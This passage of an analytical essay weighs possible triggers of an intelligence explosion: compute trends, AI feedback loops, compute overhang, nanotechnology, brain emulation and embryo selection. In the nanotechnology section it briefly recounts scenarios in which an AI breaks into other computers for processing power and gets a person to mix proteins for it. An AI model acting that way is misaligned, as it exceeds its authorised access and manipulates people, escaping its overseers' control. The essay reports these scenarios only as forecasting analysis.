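Kurzweil explains the acceleration mathematically in two different ways. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, describes a loop in which knowledge improves computers and computers add to knowledge. By itself, this loop produces only steady exponential growth. The growth rate rises because Kurzweil adds a stock of resources that also grows exponentially, as the economy puts more money into computing. If this stock stopped growing, the acceleration would stop too, so the loop can't sustain the acceleration by itself.

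The second explanation is a network effect. Kurzweil argues that when the internet doubles in size, its value to each user rises, but by much less than double. Applying the same idea to knowledge gives Moravec's equation above, in which the acceleration does sustain itself. The evidence for this explanation is weak. A sample of 49 machines can show that progress sped up, but a growing economy would explain that equally well.

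### What the models leave out

Moore's law, the best-known trend in computing, hasn't accelerated in the way Kurzweil describes. It is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. A working paper by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) puts this growth at about 35% a year and calls it remarkably steady over nearly half a century. (Kurzweil measured speed per dollar, which can behave differently.) The growth stayed steady only because the industry kept hiring more researchers. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), the published version of the paper, found that each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. According to the working paper, research productivity fell by an average of 6.8% a year.

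Solomonoff's model leaves out this decline in research productivity, because it assumes that a community of constant size keeps halving the cost of computing at the same rate forever. Including the decline changes his result only modestly. If research productivity falls by 6.8% a year while transistor density doubles every two years, each doubling needs about 15% more research than the one before. In the simple series, AI researchers also become twice as productive with each doubling, so successive doublings take 2 years, 1.15 years, 8 months and so on, for a total of about 4.7 years instead of 4.

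The same figures put r, the returns to research effort, at about five. Density grew by 35% a year while research effort grew by about 7%, so each doubling of effort brought roughly five doublings of density. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill, also puts the historical return at about five, measured in calculations per second per dollar. Fully automated research in this field would therefore accelerate even if ideas got harder to find several times as quickly as they have. This weakens Thorstad's argument against an intelligence explosion, which he based on the decline in chip research productivity.

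That calculation counts all research spending as thinking. Chip researchers also need laboratories, test equipment and factory time, and AI can't supply these by thinking faster. Forethought accepts that the return on thinking alone must be below five doublings per doubling of effort, but still expects it to be above one. Ord adds that Moore's law has needed growing amounts of capital as well as labour. If nobody paid for the next factory, better chip designs wouldn't be manufactured, and hardware could level off for a different reason from the one Vinge imagined.

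Time is a harder limit, because chip-makers need many months to bring a new technology into existing factories and produce a useful stock of chips, and years to build a new factory. If no doubling can take less than six months, however fast the researchers think, successive doublings would take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months, 6 months and so on. After ten years computers would be about 65,000 times as fast, compared with 32 times at the old pace. This would transform the industry, but the doublings would stop getting faster in less than four years.

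### Three loops at different speeds

Forethought divides the feedback from AI into three loops, according to what the AI improves. Its figures are rough guesses and leave out obstacles such as regulation and war.

| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delay | Chance that the loop alone would accelerate | Growth possible before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | all AI research | about 3 months to train a new model | 50% | a trillionfold |
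| Chip technology | all research at chip designers, manufacturers and toolmakers | many months to adapt factories and make the chips | 65% | a millionfold |
| Chip production | all labour in building and running chip factories, including mining | years to build a factory | 80% | 100,000-fold with energy captured on Earth |

The last column counts growth in effective compute, which combines the amount of hardware with the efficiency of the software. The loops with the longest delays are also the most likely to accelerate. Chip production is the most likely of all, because if robots could build everything a factory needs, including more robots, doubling their number would double their output. If the robots also improved, output would more than double.

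Forethought expects AI to automate software work first, then chip research, then chip production. AI companies can watch their own staff write software and test the results on a computer. Chip research is harder to automate because much of the industry's knowledge passes from one specialist to another inside firms that don't build AI, and researchers have to run physical experiments. Chip production also needs advanced robots, which have improved relatively slowly.

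If this order is right, a leap in chip technology is unlikely to trigger an intelligence explosion. As Eth and Davidson pointed out for Forethought, better software can run on existing chips without waiting for a factory. By the time AI systems produced a revolutionary chip, they would probably have been speeding up AI research for some time. The chip would result from the software loop and then strengthen it.

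Hardware matters more if the software loop is too weak to accelerate by itself. Suppose doubling research effort yields 0.8 doublings of efficiency in software and 0.5 in chips. Neither loop would accelerate alone, because each yields less than one doubling, but together they add 1.3 doublings of effective compute, which is enough. This is why Forethought estimates a 75% chance that software and chip technology together would accelerate, and a 90% chance that all three loops together would.

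In one scenario that Forethought finds fairly plausible, software and chip technology together are not enough to accelerate progress, which speeds up only after robots take over chip production. Progress starts at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 and eventually becomes extremely fast. In another scenario, a rapid software explosion slows down after about a thousandfold gain, and hardware later drives slower growth. The first scenario depends mainly on automating mining, transport, construction and factory work, and it's hard to see how any single invention could do all of that.

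### Quantum computers

Quantum computers are a possible route to faster hardware that doesn't depend on better factories for ordinary chips, but their largest known gains are on special problems. They use the physics of very small objects to perform certain calculations in far fewer steps. In 1994 Peter Shor found a quantum method for breaking large numbers into their prime factors, and other methods simulate molecules and materials. Lov Grover's 1996 method for searching through a list of possibilities gives a smaller gain. It needs roughly a thousand steps to search a million possibilities, but each step is much slower than on an ordinary computer and needs a lot of extra hardware to correct errors.

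Training a language model consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. Quantum methods have no established advantage of the same size for this work, and loading the numbers into a quantum computer can take as much time as the calculation saves. Quantum simulation could still help chip-makers find better materials, which would contribute to the chip technology loop but involve the same wait for factories. If a quantum computer did speed up AI training, its effect would depend, like that of the eightfold faster chip, on how much of the research AI already did.

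### Hardware that waits for software

Faster hardware can also matter long after its invention. Suppose computers become powerful enough for human-level AI before anyone knows how to program it, and engineers keep improving the hardware. When someone finds the right algorithm, it can immediately run on far more computing power than it needs. This surplus is called a compute overhang. Salamon (2011) listed it among the reasons why change might be rapid after the first human-level AI.

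Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, connected the date of an intelligence explosion with its suddenness. They contrasted two views of what holds AI back. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, represents the hardware view, arguing that AI improves at the pace at which researchers get faster machines. He predicted that cheap computers would be powerful enough in the 2020s. If he was right, the first human-level AI will arrive as soon as somebody can afford to run it, when little hardware is left for more copies. The explosion could then grow only as fast as the supply of chips.

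On the software view, the necessary ideas come slowly and one after another, however fast the machines are. In *Why early singularities are softer*, Sandberg (2010) pointed out that since 1970 hardware had improved a billionfold and the number of computer scientists had grown about twentyfold, without a comparable gain in machine intelligence. He added that ten thousand people working for one year probably can't match a thousand people working for ten. If this view is right, AI will come later and the change will be much sharper. Sandberg concluded that it is hard to argue coherently for an explosion that is both late and smooth.

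For example, suppose a company can afford the hardware for exactly one human-level AI, and the price of computing halves every two years. If someone discovers the missing algorithm immediately, the company can run one artificial researcher. If someone discovers it twenty years later, the same budget pays for about a thousand. People would remember the algorithm as the breakthrough even if it were a minor correction, but almost all of the difference between the two outcomes would come from twenty years of better chips.

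This doesn't make the correction a full trigger, because the thousand researchers would use up the idle hardware on the first day. A larger overhang would only make that first burst larger.

The prediction that an early explosion would be soft assumes that running the first human-level AI takes all the hardware its developers can afford. This assumption is weak, because with present methods, training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy. When training ends, the same chips can run a great many copies. Solomonoff noted in 1985 that the first very intelligent machine would be expensive to train but the next would be cheap, because engineers could copy the first one's memory. Chan and colleagues also rely on the difference between training and running a model when they estimate that one developer's chips could sustain millions of artificial researchers. Even if the first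 human-level AI takes all the available hardware to train, that hardware could therefore become an overhang once training ends.

The transformer also makes the two views harder to separate, because the software's full benefits became clear only with better hardware. Such an idea is unlikely to stay hidden for twenty years and then suddenly show its full benefits, because researchers will probably notice them growing as hardware improves.

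An algorithm that needed far less computing power could cause a sudden change even if every chip were already in use. Forethought estimates that a human learns with about 10^24 calculations, and considers a case in which training the first AI to match top human experts takes 10^29. An algorithm as efficient as human learning could then train 100,000 such systems with the compute previously used to train one. This is the strongest form of overhang for Byrnes's hypothesis that an undiscovered, brain-like method exists, because companies would already own the chips needed to use it.

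## Molecular nanotechnology as cause or product

A chip factory takes years to build, which limits how quickly better hardware can feed back into AI research. A machine that builds objects atom by atom might remove that limit, because it could make computers, and copies of itself, out of cheap chemicals. The engineer Eric Drexler described such a machine, which he called an assembler, in *Engines of Creation* (1986). Writers call the technology molecular nanotechnology to distinguish it from the fine powders and coatings that companies already sell as nanotechnology. Molecular nanotechnology is the main example in the older literature of an invention that could either start an intelligence explosion or result from one.

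### Drexler's two directions

Chemists usually mix molecules in a liquid and let random collisions bring them together. An assembler would work more like a factory robot arm. It would hold a reactive molecule, move it to a chosen point on a growing structure and press it there until a bond formed. Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle's *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004) explains that the force of the arm could supply the energy for reactions that would not otherwise happen. The book also quotes Drexler's warning that assemblers could not build everything that could exist.

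Drexler thought AI would speed the development of assemblers. He expected automated design systems to do much of the work of designing machines with vast numbers of precisely placed atoms. He distinguished technical AI, which solves problems about the physical world, from social AI, which deals with people. A technical AI could be a superb engineer without being able to hold a conversation. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded to prepare for nanotechnology, gives an economic reason for interest in automated design. It expects the materials and energy for atom-by-atom products to cost tens of cents per kilogram, so design might be the largest remaining cost.

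He also thought assemblers would speed up the development of AI, because they could build far smaller and faster computers. They might build a device structured like a brain but using electronic signals, which would run about a million times as fast as a human brain. At that speed, it would do a year's thinking in about half a minute. The brain uses roughly 20 watts, so a device with the same energy efficiency would need about 20 megawatts, as much as a small town.

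Together these arguments describe a loop in which better design software leads to assemblers, assemblers build better computers, and those computers run better design software. Whichever invention came first would hasten the other. Later writers often told a story in which the loop repeats. An AI breaks into other computers to gain processing power, uses it to invent an assembler, and has the assembler turn a large piece of bedrock into a supercomputer. Nanotechnology is first a product of the AI and then a cause of its further growth, but the AI could already improve itself before the assembler existed.

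### Which should come first

For about a decade, much of the discussion was about whether it would be safer for superintelligence or nanotechnology to come first. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom expected superintelligence to bring explosive progress in every field of technology, because it would do research with superhuman efficiency. He argued that superintelligence, if it came first, could help people avoid the dangers of nanotechnology, such as new weapons. Otherwise, people would have to survive those dangers and then face those of superintelligence as well.

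Bostrom repeated the argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, but added that it supports building superintelligence sooner only if the risk of building it stays the same over time. He thought the risk would probably fall over several decades, as researchers learned how to control such systems. In his view, whether superintelligence arrived before other dangerous technologies could matter more than when it arrived.

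Yudkowsky (2008) reached a similar preference in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*. He thought a safe AI should help people a great deal in dealing with nanotechnology, but he could not see how nanotechnology would help anyone make AI safe. Huge computers built by assemblers would make things worse, because more computing power lets people build an AI with less understanding of what they are doing. He illustrated this with a joke version of Moore's law, in which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every eighteen months.

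These arguments about which order to prefer rest on claims about cause and effect. Both authors thought that superintelligence would quickly lead to nanotechnology. In Yudkowsky's scenario, an AI that can predict how proteins fold orders custom DNA from commercial laboratories, gets a person to mix the resulting proteins, and uses them to build the first primitive molecular machines. He imagined this taking about a week. An AI thinking a million times as fast as a person could do about 19,000 years of thinking in that time.

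The one-week timeline is the weakest part of the scenario. Faster thinking does not speed up chemical reactions or deliveries, and a design that fails has to be revised and tested again. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that even generally superhuman AI may not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains for specialised materials and regulation all take time. But a slower transition would not undermine the argument that superintelligence leads to nanotechnology rather than the other way round, because a superintelligence can work on any problem that prevents it from building an assembler, whereas an assembler can only make things that somebody has already designed.

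### From assemblers to AI, link by link

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* calls two technologies coupled if developing one strongly tends to lead to the other, either because the second is a necessary step toward the first or because it is an obvious and irresistible use of the first. He introduced the idea to warn that speeding up a beneficial technology may also bring a dangerous one.

An assembler would trigger an intelligence explosion only if no other hard invention were needed in between. The most direct route is through computing power. Assemblers make tiny computers, the computers become abundant, and researchers use them to find an AI by trying enormous numbers of designs. Each step requires something that the previous one does not supply.

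| Link | Further invention needed |
|---|---|
| From an assembler to a nanocomputer | a design for a molecular computer that still works when some atoms are out of place |
| From one nanocomputer to abundant compute | assemblers that copy themselves reliably, with enough raw material, power and cooling |
| From abundant compute to AI | a method of search, and a test that rewards general intelligence |
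| From AI to an intelligence explosion | an AI that is better at AI research than the people and machines that found it |

The first link could be quick. Drexler expected engineers to design many nanomachines before anyone could build them. In his technical book *Nanosystems* (1992), he calculated that a compact computer made of molecular parts could carry out about 10^21 instructions a second on 100 kilowatts.

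Self-copying would provide the second link. In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler imagined a machine of about a billion atoms that places a million atoms a second, so it copies itself in 1,000 seconds. In ten hours, 36 doublings would turn one machine into about 69 billion. Growth stops when the energy or chemicals run out.

Brute search is much harder. The only search known to have produced human intelligence is evolution, and Bostrom estimated the computing power needed to repeat it. To simulate a billion years of evolving nervous systems within one year, computers would have to perform between 10^31 and 10^44 calculations a second. Even the lowest figure would require ten billion of Drexler's compact computers (counting one instruction as one calculation). They would use 10^15 watts, about fifty times as much power as humanity uses today.

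A search aimed at intelligence would need less computing power than evolution did, because most natural selection acted on other traits. If researchers found a method a million times as efficient, the lowest estimate would fall to 10,000 compact computers and one gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. The highest estimate would still be infeasible, at ten trillion times as much power. Researchers would also have to invent a test of intelligence that candidates could not pass by a trick.

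So an assembler alone would not have set off an intelligence explosion by this route. The main difficulty is finding a good search method, and the better the method, the less anyone needs nanocomputers to run it. Modern AI developed roughly this way. Developers train neural networks by calculating which small change to each parameter would reduce the errors, which is vastly more efficient than making random changes and keeping the ones that work. Yudkowsky and others were right that more compute would let people build AI without understanding intelligence in detail, but that compute came from ordinary chip factories, not assemblers.

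Nanotechnology could also lead to AI through the study of the brain. Eth (2017) compared three routes to human-level AI: building it from scratch, basing it loosely on the brain, and copying a particular brain in software. He argued that copying a brain probably requires probes small enough to record what happens inside individual cells. Such probes are a much less ambitious goal than assemblers, and researchers would still have to turn the recordings into a functioning mind.

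### Whether anyone can build an assembler

All of this assumes that assemblers are possible. The best-known critic of that assumption was Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist. In a 2001 *Scientific American* article, he began by arguing that a single assembler would take 19 million years to make about 30 grams of material, even if it formed a billion bonds a second.

Smalley recognised that objection fails if assemblers can copy themselves. If each assembler contains a billion atoms and their number doubles every 1,000 seconds, together they contain as many atoms as Smalley's sample after about 49 doublings, which takes less than 14 hours. The case for assemblers as a source of wealth or computing power therefore depends on their copying themselves, or on some equally fast way of making them.

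Smalley's main objections were about chemistry. He argued that to place one atom precisely, a machine has to control all the neighbouring atoms that take part in the reaction, and there is no room for that many fingers. He called this the "fat fingers" problem. His second objection, the "sticky fingers" problem, was that an atom would often bond to the arm carrying it, and the arm could not release it.

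Drexler replied, in an exchange of letters that *Chemical & Engineering News* published in December 2003, that he had never proposed fingers. His machines would hold and position a whole reactive molecule, and the molecule's structure would determine which bonds formed and which broke. As evidence that molecular machines could build things to order, he pointed to the ribosome, which assembles proteins in living cells by following genetic instructions.

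Smalley answered that the ribosome works in water, with the help of the cell around it, and that such chemistry cannot make materials like silicon crystals or steel. He thought that pushing two molecules together outside water would rarely produce the intended reaction. Drexler replied that his proposal did not depend on biological chemistry.

The ribosome shows that a programmable molecular builder is possible, but only for one family of products. A 2003 experiment also counts against the strongest version of Smalley's objection, that fat or sticky fingers rule out all mechanically controlled chemistry. Researchers in Osaka used the tip of a microscope to pull a single silicon atom out of a surface and put another back, by mechanical force alone.

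Placing one atom is still very far from building a factory. If an assembler put one atom in a million in the wrong place, a copy of itself made of a billion atoms would contain about a thousand errors. If some of those errors affected the parts that do the copying, the next copy would be worse. Drexler's calculations suggested that much lower error rates were possible, but nobody had built a machine to test them.

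The US National Academies reviewed the question in 2006 at Congress's request and did not take a side. The reviewers accepted that people could make theoretical calculations about such systems, but found that nobody could reliably predict their practical speeds, error rates or efficiencies, or the best line of research towards them. They recommended funding experiments that would connect the theory to working demonstrations.

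Twenty years later, nobody has built a general-purpose assembler, though researchers have become much better at placing atoms for special purposes. In 2025 the Australian company Silicon Quantum Computing reported a small quantum processor based on nine phosphorus atoms, which its engineers had positioned in silicon using a scanning microscope. The result is impressive, but it took skilled people and large instruments. The machine Drexler imagined would have to place nine atoms in about ten millionths of a second, and would also have to copy itself.

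The biological side has progressed further. In 1981 Drexler proposed engineered proteins as a first step towards more general molecular machines. The 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to David Baker for designing new proteins, and to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper for predicting protein structures with AI. AI has therefore helped with an early stage of one of Drexler's routes, while assemblers have contributed nothing to AI.

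### The last stage of an industrial explosion

Recent writers mostly expect nanotechnology to come after advanced AI. In a 2009 essay for the online magazine Edge, Bostrom had already included molecular manufacturing among the technologies that a superintelligence could develop quickly. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) predicts that AI will compress many decades of invention into a few years, and includes nanotechnology among the dangerous results. Chan and colleagues mention atom-by-atom manufacturing as something an intelligence explosion could bring forward, citing Drexler's 2013 book *Radical Abundance*.

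Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson gave nanotechnology a more definite place in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). They use that name for a feedback loop in physical production, in which machines build more and better machines. They expect it to go through three stages:

1. AI directs human workers, who become much more productive. Physical output could grow tenfold within a few years.
2. Robots replace the workers. With roughly present technology, a fully automated economy of factories and robots could double in size about once a year.
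3. Nanotechnology makes the machines far smaller and quicker to copy. The doubling time could eventually fall to days or weeks.

The yearly figure is based on what existing factories and machines can produce. The figure of days or weeks is much less certain because it rests partly on a comparison with living things, such as bacteria and insects, some of which can copy themselves that quickly. They show that fast copying is physically possible, but they evolved to reproduce, and a factory also has to make something useful.

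The last two stages would differ greatly in speed. Production grows a thousandfold in ten years if it doubles every year, and in ten weeks if it doubles every week. But copying alone, as with robots that build chip factories, gives only steady exponential growth. The growth rate rises only if something keeps improving the design.

The earlier equation for automated research shows how the two loops would interact. In the example with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.8, AI researchers on a fixed stock of compute could not sustain an acceleration. If self-copying factories double the compute every year, growth in software efficiency stops slowing and settles at λ/(β − λ) times the growth rate of compute, which is three doublings a year. If compute doubled every week, the equation would give three doublings of efficiency a week, but the time needed to train and test new models would prevent anything like that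 in practice.

The strongest case for nanotechnology as a trigger assumes that software alone is too weak to keep progress accelerating and that chip factories take years to build. Assemblers might then supply the needed hardware faster. AI systems could improve the assemblers, which would copy themselves faster and provide compute to run more AI researchers. Progress would keep accelerating until the copying time or the research reached some limit.

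But the case assumes that AI can already do the research, since extra chips do not add human researchers. An assembler invented in 1990 would have given people very powerful computers and probably great wealth, and AI would have come sooner. The explosion would still have had to wait until someone worked out how to make the computers do research.

The expected order changed mainly because AI advanced much faster than nanotechnology. In 1986 both AI engineers and assemblers were distant prospects, and either could plausibly have come first. Since then, ordinary chips have improved enough to train AI systems that write software and help with research, so AI no longer needs assemblers for computing power. Assemblers still need an enormous amount of design work, which AI is becoming good at. The software loop can also start in existing data centres, while progress in nanotechnology depends on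 laboratories making each new part.

Drexler's own work moved in the same direction with *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which describes AI research becoming automated piece by piece, through many specialised systems that improve one another's tools. That process can start without an assembler or a single self-improving machine.

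## Brain emulation and enhanced human brains

The human brain can already do AI research, so some writers expect an intelligence explosion to start with copied or enhanced human brains. Engineers might copy a particular brain in software, a process called whole brain emulation. Biologists and surgeons might instead improve human brains by selecting embryos or connecting people to computers. Neither approach requires an insight into how intelligence works, because evolution has already produced a working brain.

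### From a brain to a running program

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, described how engineers might copy a brain, drawing on a workshop held in Oxford the year before. The work has three parts:

1. Scanning: technicians preserve a dead brain chemically, cut it into extremely thin slices and photograph each slice under a microscope. The workshop thought the images would have to show details of 5 nanometres in slices 50 nanometres thick, since the thinnest nerve fibres are only about 50 nanometres wide.
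2. Translation: software traces every fibre from slice to slice, finds the synapses (the junctions between neurons), identifies the type of each cell and estimates how strongly it responds to signals.
3. Simulation: a computer works out from moment to moment how each part reacts to its neighbours. It also simulates a body and surroundings, so that the brain has something to sense and control.

To emulate a brain, engineers in principle need to understand only its small parts. *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) compares the task to moving a program to a new type of computer, which a programmer who knows the language can do without knowing how the program works.

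A brain emulation would reproduce the processes inside a brain as well as their results. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with a language model trained on a person's diary. Even if the model wrote exactly like that person, it would probably make up an answer when asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary. Because an emulation would reproduce the underlying processes, it would either have the memory or report that it was missing.

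Nobody knows how much detail an emulation needs. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a model in which neurons only collect signals and fire would take about 10^18 calculations a second. Tracking the electrical state of every part of each neuron would take 10^22, and tracking individual molecules would take 10^43. Most of the workshop's participants expected the necessary detail to lie between the simple model and one that also includes the cell's chemistry, which would take 10^25. The physicist Richard Jones, whose objection appears in the notes of *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, argues that an emulation would have to include molecules and is therefore infeasible.

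### Why the last part to arrive matters

A brain emulation can't run until scanning, translation of the scans into a working model, and computing power are all good enough. The one that arrives last determines how sudden the change is. If scanning or translation comes last, there will be a compute overhang, meaning enough spare computing power for the emulation's owners to run many copies at once. If computing power comes last, the number of emulations will grow only as computing gets cheaper.

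How much warning people get also depends on which requirement for brain emulation is met last. A mouse has about 0.1% as many synapses as a human, so Sandberg and Bostrom expected computers to be powerful enough to emulate a mouse brain 11 to 19 years before they could emulate a human one. If hardware came last, working mouse emulations would give people those years to prepare. If neuroscience came last, the breakthrough could follow decades of little apparent progress.

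Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, generated 100,000 possible futures with random dates for when the necessary hardware, neuroscience and scanning would be ready. Hardware came last in 56% of them, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. With different data on computer prices, neuroscience came last in 51% and hardware in 32%. Half of the successful futures in the main version had an emulation by 2064, and only 2.4% had one before 2040. Sandberg warned that these results mostly reflect his own guesses about the inputs.

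He also calculated how many emulations a million dollars would buy on the first day. When hardware was the last requirement to be met, it never bought more than one. In the other futures it often bought up to a thousand, and in some extreme cases many billions, because the brain turned out to be simple and the breakthrough came very late. He was unsure how seriously to take those cases.

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a simplified mouse neuron takes 0.3 to 4 million calculations a second and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. At the same rate per neuron, a human brain's 86 billion neurons would need at most about 3 × 10^17 calculations a second, which a few hundred AI chips can do. But they would need 1.3 to 2.6 million gigabytes of memory. The most advanced chip the paper mentions holds 288 gigabytes, so one emulation would need roughly 4,500 to 9,000 chips. By this rough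 estimate, a company with a million such chips could run 110 to 220 emulations.

The true number would probably be lower, since human neurons have more connections than mouse neurons and the chips also have to exchange signals quickly. But if simple models of neurons are enough, the computing power for the first emulation already exists, and scanning or neuroscience will be the last requirement to be met. If an emulation needs 10^22 calculations a second, emulating one person would take millions of chips, and hardware would probably be the last requirement instead. The size of the jump therefore depends on how much detail an emulation needs, which is still unknown.

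### One researcher becomes thousands

Brain emulation is a candidate trigger because emulations could be copied. Hanson told Gizmodo that "We take decades to build", and every person needs separate training. An emulated researcher would be a file, so once one had learned a field, anyone with its file and enough hardware could start a thousand more with the same knowledge.

In the comments on Hanson's *Emulations Go Foom* (2008), one of the posts in the debate with Yudkowsky, the researcher Carl Shulman argued that emulation could give a laboratory millions of experts with the same aims, where before it could hire only thousands. He imagined emulations that study for a hundred years in eight hours, then split into a million copies running a thousand times as fast as a person. In a month, the copies would do about 83 million years of work. Shulman thought they would probably write a superhuman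 AI in that time, especially with working brains to experiment on.

Those 83 million years would be worth much less than they seem. Hanson acknowledged in his 1994 essay that copies of one person think alike, which is a disadvantage in creative work. In the equation for research, this means a lower λ. If λ fell from 0.6 to 0.3, a thousand times as many researchers would make research only eight times as fast, instead of 63 times. Running the same team faster avoids this problem because it adds no researchers, but the team still has to wait for experiments.

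Even a huge workforce of emulations would provide only a burst of speed unless it could keep improving itself. Yudkowsky's first reaction to Hanson's scenario was that emulations are just people in silicon, so they would produce "more of the same but faster" and not an intelligence explosion. Chalmers also doubted that engineers could easily extend brain emulation beyond human intelligence.

Hanson thought the first emulations would probably include far too much detail, and that engineers could easily cut the computing they needed by several orders of magnitude before further savings became hard to find. If the total reduction were a thousandfold, the same chips would eventually run a thousand times as many emulated researchers, and then this source of growth would end. Cunningham and colleagues describe this kind of growth spurt. Yudkowsky replied that anyone who understood emulations well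 enough to make them a thousand times as efficient could also make them more intelligent.

If people had built emulations before AI could do research, I think emulation would have been a good candidate for a trigger. It would have replaced almost all human labour in research, which is the change that raises the growth exponent. The acceleration would have continued if the emulated researchers found enough ways to improve emulations, or if they designed an AI that was easier to improve than a brain.

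### Hanson's economy of copied workers

Hanson's 1994 essay describes how copying emulated brains would affect the economy but doesn't give a growth rate. He imagines a contract lawyer whose emulation agrees to make copies of itself as long as each can earn enough to live on. Investors lend the copies money for their hardware, and the copies repay it from their wages. If even a few people agree to this, their copies can fill whole professions. The number of workers then grows as fast as factories can make hardware for them, and wages fall while total wealth rises.

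Later estimates of growth were based on history. In *Economics Of The Singularity*, an IEEE Spectrum article, Hanson explains that world output doubled about every 900 years in the farming era and about every 15 years after the Industrial Revolution, about 60 times as fast. The earlier change from hunting to farming had sped up growth even more. According to a passage that Econlib quotes, another change like these would speed up growth by a factor of 60 to 250, and output would double in a week to a month. Output could begin to double annually within three years of the first clear departure from normal growth, then increase a millionfold in two more years. The website for Hanson's 2016 book *The Age of Em* gives a doubling time of a few weeks.

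The weekly figure doesn't follow from the speed-ups, since fifteen years divided by 60 is three months, and divided by 250 is about three weeks. There is also little reason to trust a pattern based on two events when Hanson says nobody knows precisely how or why one of them, the Industrial Revolution, happened.

Hanson's forecast also assumes that human-level AI is so hard to design that emulation arrives first, that human labour is still valuable when it does, and that some capable people are willing to be copied for low pay. Finally, it assumes that governments fail to stop them. Hanson thought a ban in some countries would only delay the change, and that a delay would make it more sudden because hardware would keep improving.

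Finney (2004), in a post titled *Robin Hanson*, noticed a possible contradiction between Hanson's forecast for emulations and an argument in another of his essays. Hanson had argued there that a single new technology was unlikely to produce very high growth quickly, because the world economy takes a long time to absorb even very useful technologies such as the computer. One answer is that emulations would add to the supply of workers, which normally can't grow quickly, whereas computers make existing workers more productive. This doesn't fully resolve the difficulty because, as Hanson accepted, every new worker has to learn a particular job, often from colleagues who would at first be humans working at ordinary speed.

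Hanson expected emulation to make the world economy grow much faster, perhaps doubling every month. But he also expected growth to settle at this new rate, as it had after farming and industry, rather than keep accelerating, at least until some further change.

### What researchers have scanned so far

In 2025 researchers were still far from emulating a mammal. Their progress on synapse-level wiring diagrams, or connectomes, looked like this, according to Zanichelli and colleagues:

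| Animal | Wiring mapped by 2025 |
|---|---|
| Roundworm | about ten complete nervous systems of roughly 300 neurons each |
| Fruit fly | a complete female brain, and a complete male brain and nerve cord |
| Zebrafish larva | several whole brains imaged, with corrections to the maps still under way |
| Mouse | one cubic millimetre of cortex, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses |
| Human | about one cubic millimetre of cortex, with only 104 neurons fully checked |

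Models built from wiring maps of the whole fly brain can already predict which neurons respond during feeding and grooming. But no model yet does well on all ten of Zanichelli and colleagues' criteria, which include learning and the effects of chemical signals. Most models almost entirely omit these signals, which change how the same circuit behaves.

A wiring diagram doesn't show how strongly each cell responds, so researchers also have to record living brains. The most complete recordings capture about 80% of the brain at once in larval zebrafish and half of the neurons in roundworms, and the equipment is usually too slow to catch single signals. In mice, researchers can record about a million neurons, or 1% of the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues expect physical limits to prevent complete recordings of mammal brains for the foreseeable future. They recommend learning how structure determines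 function in small animals and applying the result to large ones.

AI tools have removed much of the work of mapping brains. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom listed the automatic identification of cells and connections among the hardest parts to forecast, because few people outside the field had a reason to develop it. Machine learning has since taken over much of the tracing. Along with faster microscopes, it has cut the cost of mapping a neuron from about $16,500 for the first roundworm to roughly $100 for recent zebrafish. The latest methods make at most a tenth as many errors of some important kinds, so people spend less time correcting them. AI has also helped to compress the images, which matters because images of a human brain would fill more than two billion terabytes.

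At $100 per neuron, a mouse brain would still cost about $7 billion and a human brain more than $8 trillion. Mammalian neurons are also larger and harder to trace. Further AI progress could lower these costs and help infer a cell's behaviour from its shape, but AI can't by itself slice tissue, run microscopes or record a living animal. AI is speeding up the field a great deal, but new chemical and optical methods are also advancing it. Expansion microscopy, one of the most promising, swells the tissue so that ordinary light can reveal its details.

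Brain emulation is a likely product of AI-driven research. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly towards it. AI companies employ thousands and already use AI for part of their research. Hardware also favours AI, since a million chips would hold at most a couple of hundred emulated people, compared with the millions of AI researchers in Chan and colleagues' estimate.

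Brain research might still help trigger an intelligence explosion without producing an emulation. Sandberg suggested in *Why early singularities are softer* that work on emulation could lead to insights into how thinking works, which AI developers would use. A good map of the cortex might reveal the simple learning method that Byrnes believes is there, and developers could then use that method without a complete scan of anyone's brain.

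### Choosing embryos

Embryo selection would make future researchers themselves more intelligent. Couples who use in vitro fertilisation often have several embryos, and laboratories can read the DNA of each. Thousands of genetic variants each have a tiny effect on intelligence. A polygenic score adds up the estimated effects of the variants an embryo carries, and parents could choose the embryo with the highest score.

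In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), Shulman and Bostrom estimated how much embryo selection could raise IQ. They assumed that the predicted IQs of one couple's embryos would have a standard deviation of 7.5 points. The expected gain is 7.5 points times the number of standard deviations by which the best embryo typically exceeds the average.

| Embryos to choose from | Best embryo, in standard deviations above average | Expected gain in IQ points |
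|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 18.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 24.3 |

Choosing from more embryos soon brings little extra benefit, so Shulman and Bostrom also considered repeated selection. Scientists would grow eggs and sperm from the stem cells of the best embryos, combine them to make new embryos, and select again. With ten embryos in each round, they estimated gains of up to 65 IQ points after five rounds and up to 130 after ten.

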